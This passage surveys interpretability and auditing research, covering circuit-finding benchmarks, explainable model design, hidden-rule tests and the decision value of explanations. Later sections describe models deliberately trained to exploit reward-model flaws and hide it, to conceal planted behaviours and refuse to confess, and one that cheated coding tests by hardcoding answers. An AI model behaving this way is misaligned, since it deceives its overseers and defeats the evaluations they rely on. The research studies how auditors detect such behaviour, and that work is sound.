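1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its answer.
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in a chosen way, and save the activation of the component.
3. Run the original prompt again with the saved activation in place of the component's own, and compare the answer with what the claim predicts.

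Suppose a prompt states that a box is brown and asks for its colour. The options are A grey, B black, C white and D brown. To test whether a certain activation represents the position of the correct option or its letter, researchers write a counterfactual prompt in which the options are labelled K, L, M and N, and brown comes second. They copy the activation from this prompt into the model's run on the original prompt. The model should then answer "B" if the activation represents the position, or "L" if it represents the letter.

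The experiment that replaced Texas with California used a similar idea, but the researchers pushed the "Texas" units far outside their normal range. An interchange intervention only sets a component to values it actually has on some prompt.

Passing the test shows that the activation affects the answer as predicted for the prompt pairs tested, but it doesn't rule out other claims that predict the same answers. Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of toy models in which several circuits and interpretations all met the accepted criteria. The choice of counterfactual also affects what the test measures. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing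 the right name.

### Comparing methods on the same tests

Researchers often test a new method on their own tasks with their own measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to address this. The benchmark uses fixed pairs of original and counterfactual prompts for four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It compares methods in two tracks on a private test set.

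The circuit track measures fidelity at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, so that a method can't score well just because it was tested at a size that suits it. It reports two scores because fidelity can exceed 1, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that make wrong answers more likely. One score rises with the circuit's performance, even when the circuit outperforms the model. The other measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction, and is more useful to an auditor who wants to understand the model's mistakes. One additional model contains a circuit that the team built in, so the connections can be checked directly.

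The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find where a model represents a given variable, such as the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search worked best. It uses examples with known values of the variable to learn which directions in an activation represent it. Units from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the raw activation. This is a poor result for tools meant to isolate concepts, but the comparison favours distributed alignment search, which requires someone to suspect that the variable exists and supply examples of it. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody was looking for.

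On the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or trained a set of switches that keep or remove connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements from a later competition. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects gave better circuits, and more flexible, non-linear ways of extracting variables also did substantially better. A shared benchmark makes such progress easier to measure, but a high rank shows only that a method works well on these tasks and models, and most of the models are far smaller than the leading systems.

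### Checking what a component does

After researchers find a circuit, someone still has to describe what each part does. In natural models, researchers can only compare a new description with other evidence or an earlier analysis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the correct descriptions are known.

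It contains 84 small models, each based on a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turns the program into a network, and further training gives the network more natural weights while preserving the circuit. The team calls these circuits semi-synthetic. Because each component corresponds to a variable in the program, the researchers could write accurate descriptions of all 163 components. For example, in one model, one component marks whether each token is "x", and a second calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

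Language model agents then explained the circuits. For each component, an agent examined its activations, proposed a role and wrote code to test the proposal with interventions. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent tried another. At the end, it assigned the component to one of five categories, described its role and worked out what the whole circuit did.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
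|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so always choosing it would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are more informative. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues counted the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

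The stronger agents usually based their proposals on what they had observed, but failed more often when testing them. Some wrote incomplete tests or code that didn't run, and some never settled on an answer. An auditor should therefore check how an agent tested a description, even if the description fits the first observations. Newer models may do better, but the circuits, which have two components on average and ten at most, are easier than those in most real models.

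The team also tried the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. This suggests that the approach can work outside the benchmark. However, the circuit came from a published analysis, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may recall the answer for such circuits instead of finding it.

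### Inputs and activations the model never saw

Many of these tests share a weakness because they change something and assume that the model will still respond normally. Deleting words can leave a sentence unlike any in the training data, and setting a payment's amount to zero can produce a payment that no customer could make. If the score then falls, the feature may have mattered, or the model may be responding unpredictably to a strange input, so an accurate explanation can fail the test and an inaccurate one can pass.

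Altering activations causes the same problem. Setting an activation to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use. Replacing it with its average makes this less likely, and an interchange intervention uses a value from a real run. But that run used a different prompt from the one the rest of the network is processing, so the combination of activations may never occur in normal use.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training the model on the altered states so that it learns to handle them. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

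|actual change in the score − predicted change| ≤ a set tolerance

The second, validity, requires the intervention to produce states like those that occurred during the model's training. Otherwise, even an accurate prediction may describe only how the model responds to unrealistic states.

### A model built to be explained

The team works at Guide Labs, where it built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to meet these conditions. Steerling learns to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, with a special mask token standing for each missing word. Because the mask appears so often in training, it can also represent a missing word in a test.

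To explain outputs in terms of concepts, the team added a module just before the model's output layer. It rewrites the final activation as a sum of three parts:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The team extracted more than 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model learns about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three contributions. If a concept contributes 2 to a token's score, removing that contribution from the sum lowers the score by exactly 2. For this kind of intervention, the stated contribution therefore matches the measured effect by design.

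After the second of three training stages, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the output scores. Because this figure includes unnamed concepts, it doesn't show how much of an output an analyst could explain in words. A language model rated how well each named concept's label matched the tokens that the concept promotes, and the ratings averaged 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

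Even exact contributions can have misleading labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but an auditor checking for discrimination could miss the gender information. They trained the model to keep named and unnamed concepts separate, but their measure of the overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 in the final stage of training, which taught the model to follow instructions.

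The attributions to input words have weaker support. The team calculates them with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. Training included both the mask and the real word, but not the blends between them that the method also uses. The team reports four interpretability measures, but none of them tests whether these attributions predict the effect of masking a word.

An experiment on steering, which adds a concept's direction to the model's activations to make it write about that concept, shows why validity matters. After the first stage of training, steering scored an average of 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the concept, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt. But the quality of the text scored only 0.97, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The team concluded that the model had no way to respond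 properly because its training had not included such additions. After the second stage, which did include them, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

Steerling's explanations also cover only part of the process. The module shows which concepts contributed to the output, but not how the layers below it computed them. For the Dallas prompt, it might show that a concept such as "Texas" contributed, but not whether the model had inferred the state from the city. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

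The module's effect on the model's ability is hard to isolate. The team trained smaller models with and without it, using widely varying amounts of computing power, and concluded that it lowers ability by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. They compared the full-size Steerling only with other developers' models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks, before instruction training | Average on six benchmarks, after instruction training |
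|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling was about 11% below the average of the six models the team compared it with, including Gemma 7B. Afterwards, it was about 26% below the average of the other five. Less computing power, different data and the unusual training method could all contribute to the gap. We can't tell how much of it comes from the interpretability module without a model of the same size that differs only in lacking that module.

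A developer who wants these properties also has to plan for them before training. Madsen and colleagues expect fine-tuning an existing model to give weaker guarantees, so the approach is of little use to an auditor whose bank has already bought a model.

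## Do process-level explanations beat attribution when the right answer is known?

Researchers can use the small networks with compiled circuits to grade descriptions of components against a known answer. They can do the same for whole behaviours by training a model to follow a hidden rule or pursue a hidden aim, then asking investigators to work out what it is. If investigators succeed more often with one tool than with another, the better tool provided useful information, whatever its score on a fidelity test.

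The comparison has to include investigators who have no special tool but can still read the model's answers or chat with it. Otherwise, a tool may get credit for finding hidden information that questioning the model would have revealed.

Planting a behaviour makes the test less realistic. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench*, narrow training changes a small part of what a model represents, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. Researchers also choose behaviours they can state in a sentence, and real faults may be harder to describe.

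### A hidden rule for buying cars

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, compared attribution with tools that examine a model's internals. They fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, 720 times to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. The description has ten fields, including brand, condition, year and price, and the rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of them. For example, a one-field rule might be to buy the car if it is used. The other scenarios involve choosing films and judging whether a request breaks a policy.

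The models also differed in the reasons they had learned to give for their decisions. One group gave honest reasons, another gave none, and a third gave false reasons taken from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one.

An automated investigator then tried to work out each rule:

1. It saw ten random cases with the model's decisions.
2. It also received one tool's output for those ten cases, or nothing extra.
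3. GPT-5.1 used this information to write down a rule.
4. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cases. The score was the share of the model's decisions that it predicted correctly.

One tool in the test was to ask the model for its reason by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. Another, the logit lens, converts an intermediate activation directly into the words it makes more likely.

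| Added to the ten cases | Honest reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| RelP attribution | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

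On this test, attribution beat the process-level tools. Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when those reasons were honest. When the model gave no reasons or false ones, the two attribution methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit in any condition. RelP counts as feature attribution here because it scored the ten input fields, although Arora and colleagues used it to find circuits.

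The advantage was larger for identifying the right fields than for predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored field identification with F1, which rewards naming relevant fields and penalises naming irrelevant ones. Without reasons from the model, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict decisions, an investigator who knows that price matters must also find the price at which the decision changes, and ten cases may not show it. With four-field rules, every tool's accuracy was between 57% and 61%.

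RelP also helped more when the investigator had less other evidence. With only three cases, it added about ten points when the model gave no reasons or false ones, and this gain shrank as the number of cases grew. The investigator couldn't choose its cases. An auditor who could query the model freely could change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed, so she might gain less from an attribution.

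A simple program with no access to the model's internals did about as well as gradient attribution. It generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that conflicted with the ten cases, and had the rest vote on each new case. Its accuracy was 76.3% with honest reasons, 77.1% with none and 78.5% with false ones. The program was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree, which is a considerable advantage. Still, its success suggests that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the ten cases, and that attribution may have helped partly by making up for this.

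### How much an internal tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone learns from the tool's output about the model's decision on a new case when they already have the ten cases, the model's stated reasons and the details of the new case. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats. The tool can add nothing if I is 0, and at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or five percentage points, if I is 0.005.

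The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. The predictor improves only if the tool's output changes its estimate of how likely a "yes" is, and the mutual information limits how much that estimate can change on average.

An internal tool can help only to the extent that it provides information about the model's decisions that is missing from the transcript and the stated reasons. If the stated reasons accurately describe the model's whole rule, the tool has no such information to add. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the resulting risk that researchers credit an internal tool with a discovery they could have made by asking the model.

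The limit applies to a predictor that makes perfect use of all its information. A real investigator can gain more, because a tool may put information the investigator already had into a more usable form. It can also gain nothing from an informative tool that it can't interpret. The poor results for attribution graphs therefore don't prove that the graphs contained no information about the rule.

### What the tools picked up

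The output for a single car shows why the attributions helped. One model's rule was to buy any used car, and it was given a used white 2016 BMW priced at $37,259. RelP gave the highest score to condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82), and the lowest to colour (0.91). Price scored nearly as high as condition, so it helps to compare the scores over all ten cases. The model had learned to give no reasons, so its answer stopped after "yes, because". The logit lens mostly produced punctuation in the early layers and "yes" in the later ones.

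One version of the sparse autoencoder tool returned units for the condition of items, but also for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. The investigator couldn't tell which of these affected the decision, because a model given the word "BMW" will represent the brand whether or not its decision rule uses it.

Gradient attribution instead measures how sensitive the choice between "yes" and "no" is to each field. If the brand doesn't affect the decision, its score is low, even if the model clearly represents BMW.

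To check this explanation, Zhong and colleagues analysed 80 car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the rule. The figures were 47% and 2% for the logit lens, 3% and 56% for RelP, and 5% and 19% for plain gradients. Sparse autoencoder scores were no better than chance at separating relevant fields from irrelevant ones.

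This doesn't explain why the attribution graphs did poorly, since they also trace influence on the output. One possible reason is that the graphs used ready-made transcoders, which came from the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned versions. The graphs were also so long that the team had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 to read. A better format might help, but an AI research agent tried 78 versions of the investigator over 25 hours and found only small improvements on RelP. It tried and discarded sparse autoencoders and other internal signals.

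### A hidden aim

In Pando, the answer is always a set of fields in the prompt, but a model's aim may not appear in the prompt at all. The best-known test in which the answer is an aim uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits flaws in reward models. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot.

Anthropic first trained Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 flaws shared by all reward models. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and another was a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal this. In one example, the model included chocolate in a sushi recipe and said that it adds depth of flavour. An attribution for "chocolate" might highlight the word "recipe", but it couldn't show that reward models were the reason.

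*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, later the same year, replaced the human teams with AI agents and reports that an agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models. On the reward-exploiting model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

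They therefore ran a new contest in 2026 with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), both trained only on general text. To win, the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to show that the model knew its odd habits were documented flaws in reward models; finding the chocolate habit alone did not count.

Investigators who had the NLA but not the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Those with neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's description of an activation mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had units for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably raise the win rate in any condition.

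The NLA also helped when investigators could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when they had only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They searched that data for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did worse with the full set because they expected the fault to come from later stages of training and mostly searched the data from those stages.

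This is evidence that a description of activations can reveal something missing from the prompt, but the advantage is limited. Investigators with the NLA but no training data still failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the odd habits. The team also read the layer where earlier research had found the relevant concept. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose. The contest didn't include an attribution tool, so the win rates don't directly show that the NLA does better than attribution.

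A better dictionary might improve on the sparse autoencoder's result. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a dictionary shared by several models, with a second dictionary for what the shared one misses in a new model. The second dictionary ranked a planted mechanism first in all six runs. Two conventional alternatives both failed on the one model family where the researchers retrained them for comparison.

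### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. Each version learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations. The team then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

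The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each target model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the target. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, for example ones that made the target continue raw text or write the user's next message.

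Five internal tools did worse on average: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
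| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some gains were much larger than the averages. For one type of model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But two of the prompting tools revealed it in 15. None of the internal tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while making the model write the user's messages revealed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

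AuditBench doesn't include feature attribution either, so these results compare internal tools with prompting. An auditor with access to a model's activations can nearly always prompt the model too, so she needs to know whether an internal tool adds anything to good prompting.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

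Thousands of such experiments provided known answers without anyone having to plant them. A second AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6%.

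Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they put something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. In the Taboo game, an investigator can look for a word that appears in the activations but not in the prompt. With the random-number function, "max" and "min" are already visible, and the investigator has to work out that they caused the mistake. The test didn't include feature attribution, which at least estimates the influence of each part of the input.

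The same team also re-examined the published cases in which NLAs had helped to diagnose Claude, including the calculation of 491 and the sudden switches to Russian. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes the cases weaker evidence that NLAs find causes nobody would have thought of, though an NLA may still help an auditor decide which guess to pursue.

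### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of question. If a fault lies in how an output depends on listed inputs, attribution or direct queries can find it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor with only query access to 32 clinical models found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, although many of the other problems it reported didn't hold up when checked. Attribution can't identify the answer when it is an idea that appears nowhere in the input, as with reward-model flaws.

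How the model learned the behaviour also seems to matter. The reward-exploiting model had read documents describing what it would later do, so it had learned words for its aim. Pando's models had learned their rules only from examples. AuditBench used both kinds of training on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and its internal tools helped mainly on the models trained on documents. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast with Pando, though nobody has repeated one of these tests on models that differ only in size.

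Training can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's models and found that they had lost some general conversational ability. They retrained the models to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect the damage. Most other tools did not show this pattern.

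The tools weren't equally well matched to the models they were used on. In the reward-model contest, the NLA started as a copy of the model being investigated, whereas Pando used dictionaries made for the original Gemma and didn't test a verbalizer. A fair comparison would use versions of each method made for the same model.

The investigators in the recent contests were language models, so the scores also depend on how well they used the tools. Wang and colleagues ran an investigator with RelP five times on the same three-field Pando model. It wrote a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. In AuditBench, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the problems' input and output formats, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed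 the cheating.

A more capable investigator might have followed that lead. But Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger models, and even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain. So for the behaviours they studied, a weak investigator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

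## How can the value of an explanation to a decision be measured?

The contests with planted behaviours scored a tool by whether investigators found the right answer. A fraud reviewer has to block or release a payment, so an explanation is useful to her if it helps her choose better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could improve such decisions.

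### Putting a value on information

A decision problem in their framework has actions, states, utilities and signals. The reviewer's actions are to block or to release. The states are what she is unsure of, here whether the payment is fraudulent. A utility scores each action in each state, and a signal is anything she sees before deciding, such as the payment's details or an explanation.

An ideal reasoner knows how often each signal occurs with each state, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If R(V) is the reasoner's average score with signal V, and R(∅) is the best average score with no signal, then:

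value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

Suppose 30% of flagged payments are fraudulent, and a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With no other information, the best policy is to release every payment, which scores 0.7 on average. The bank also has a customer record that the fraud model never received. This record splits the flagged payments into a quarter with 90% fraud and three quarters with 10%. A reviewer who blocks the first group and releases the second is right 90% of the time in each, so her average score is 0.9. The record's value is the increase of 0.2, or 20 more correct decisions per 100 flagged payments.

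Information that never changes a decision is worth nothing. If the record split the alerts into halves with 40% and 20% fraud, never blocking would still be best and would still score 0.7. But suppose missing a fraud carries a loss of 3 and blocking a genuine payment a loss of 1. The reviewer should then block whenever the chance of fraud is above 25%. Without the record she blocks everything, for an average loss of 0.7. With it she releases the 20% half, which reduces the average loss to 0.6. When the right utilities are unclear, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the information's value for a range of utilities and reporting the lowest.

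### Why an attribution adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

Their central result concerns explanations that a program computes only from the input x and the model's prediction ŷ, as SHAP does. For anyone who has both, the explanation z contains no further information about the state s:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The probability of fraud doesn't change, so neither do the best action and the expected score. An ideal reasoner with all the information the model had would gain nothing even from the prediction.

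The argument also applies to activations and circuits when the question is about the case. A fixed network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain a fact about the payment that the input lacks. If neither the input nor the training data included the customer record, no sparse autoencoder or verbalizer can recover it.

However, the ideal reasoner already knows how often payments with each combination of inputs are fraudulent, which the model had to learn from a large number of payments. A real reviewer doesn't, so she can learn a pattern from a score or an internal unit. The fraud rate among similar past payments could also be the most useful line on her screen, even though it adds nothing for the ideal reasoner. The customer record would help both the reviewer and the ideal reasoner.

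An explanation computed from the input and the prediction can therefore help only because people don't extract everything the input contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. In classical information theory, processing data can't add to the information in it. Xu and colleagues measure the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, which processing can increase. For example, a log of 500 purchases may already show that a payment is ten times the customer's usual amount, but a reviewer with thirty seconds benefits from having this pointed out.

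A reviewer still needs some prior knowledge to use an attribution. If she roughly knows what fraud looks like, she can compare the attribution with her expectations and decide whether to trust the prediction. Someone who has no idea how the inputs or the predictions relate to fraud can't make that comparison and needs an explanation that gives her direct information about the state, such as how likely the prediction is to be right.

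### Three values to compare

Guo and colleagues recommend estimating three quantities, where X is the full input:

- **The most an explanation could add:** R(X) − R(∅)
- **The part people don't already capture:** R(X) − R(people's decisions)
- **The measured effect:** people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The first depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation. For the second, the ideal reasoner sees people's decisions instead of the input. This separates what people have noticed from how well they act on it. For example, a reviewer whose decisions were always wrong would score 0, but an ideal reasoner could reverse them all and score 1. The third requires an experiment that shows the explanation to some people and not to others.

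Suppose the bank puts the customer record on the reviewers' screens. The record is now part of the input, which as a whole is worth 0.2. The reviewers block 60% of the high-risk quarter, overlook the rest, and score 0.82. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions would also score 0.82, so an explanation could add at most 0.08. If highlighting the record raised the reviewers' score to 0.86, the measured effect would be 0.04, half of the possible gain.

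In a medical example, Guo and colleagues considered whether to send a patient for a biopsy based on a chest X-ray. The state was whether the patient had a heart problem, which they inferred from two blood tests. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the heart problem and 0 if not, while no biopsy always scored 0.5. Using the X-rays perfectly would add about 0.12 to the score, roughly a quarter of the score without them.

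They then calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation without seeing the X-ray. Examples of similar patients, with either the same prediction or the opposite one, carried more information than LIME or SHAP scores. All the explanations carried much less information than the X-ray and added little to the human decisions. But these decisions came from a rule the researchers applied to radiologists' reports, and no doctor saw the explanations. The ranking is therefore not evidence that doctors would do better with examples. The clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues doubted that examples would help in urgent care.

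The estimates also depend on how the researchers group the data. Every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner could memorise which image goes with which outcome and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues cluster similar cases and accept a clustering only if it works about as well on new cases.

The framework can also help interpret experiments with people. In one published study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The difference could be chance, and much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading. In a second study, on the sentiment of product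 reviews, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already captured. Accuracy rose or fell by no more than 2 percentage points.

Knowing what people miss can also improve the explanation itself. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the model could use them but people couldn't interpret them. Seeing the prediction alone reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding SHAP scores made no real difference (5.88). When the display also highlighted the features that gave the model information missing from people's own guesses, the reduction was 6.94 points, about one point more. The task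 was designed so that the model had information people lacked.

### When the question is about the model

For an auditor, the unknown state may be which model is running or how it was trained. The central result doesn't apply here, because two models can make the same prediction from the same input and still have different activations. Internal evidence can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information.

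Suppose an auditor thinks the bank is equally likely to be running Model 1, which outputs 1 only when a payment has both a large amount and a new device, or Model 2, which adds 0.5 for each. For a payment with both features, the models give the same output and the same Shapley values, so she can only guess and will be right half the time. Removing one feature and rerunning the model shows her which one the bank uses. This raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 1, so the query is worth 0.5. An internal tool would add nothing after that query, consistent with the limit Zhong and colleagues proved. It could add something if the models agreed on every input she could try but differed on others.

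Guo and colleagues tested such a case with two language models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. For each prompt, they had one of the models, picked at random, continue it. The task was to tell whether that model had been trained on toxic comments, using the prompt, the continuation and descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder units. For an ideal reasoner, the value of the descriptions rose up to the third unit and then levelled off.

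Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the human auditor's decisions in this audit. One or two descriptions didn't improve its accuracy, while three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions, so they may have been easier for it to use than for a person.

Guo and colleagues also report that three units came within about 4% of the most that could be gained from the full input. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the value they attribute to the input already includes the information in the explanation. They assigned the models at random, so a prompt alone contains no information about which model continued it, and their method clusters the inputs only after sorting them by explanation and prediction.

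### From the model to the world

Scientists sometimes want to use a model to learn how a disease or a physical system works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't justify such a claim. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases:

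1. **A shortcut that fails elsewhere.** Networks trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Saliency maps correctly showed this. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.
2. **A shortcut that never fails.** Suppose sick patients are positioned differently for the X-ray at every hospital anyone can test. A model that reads the position and a model that reads the disease would make identical predictions, so more data of the same kind couldn't separate them. Someone would have to create the deciding case, for instance by imaging every patient in the same position.
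3. **A perfect model.** Two models can match the world on every input and still compute their answers differently. A faithful explanation of each would describe a different mechanism, and at most one of these could be the world's.

Planetary orbits provide a good test because the right answer is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula was nonsensical and different for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model that was given the masses, velocities and positions directly, the formula was Newton's law.

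Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) avoided this failure in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing how the transformer received positions and adding noise in training. The transformer then fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, when it could use many past positions, and represented forces, as Newton did, when it could use only a few. Both networks had learned to predict the same orbits, but a faithful explanation would describe geometry for the first and forces for the second.

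Oh and Jin consider the objection that researchers could build the right causal assumptions into a model. They reply that this part of the structure would then come from the researchers, not the explanation. The orbit experiment partly supports them, since restricting the history amounts to assuming that only recent positions matter. But that assumption doesn't include the law of gravity, so a weak assumption from outside may let a model learn a good deal more.

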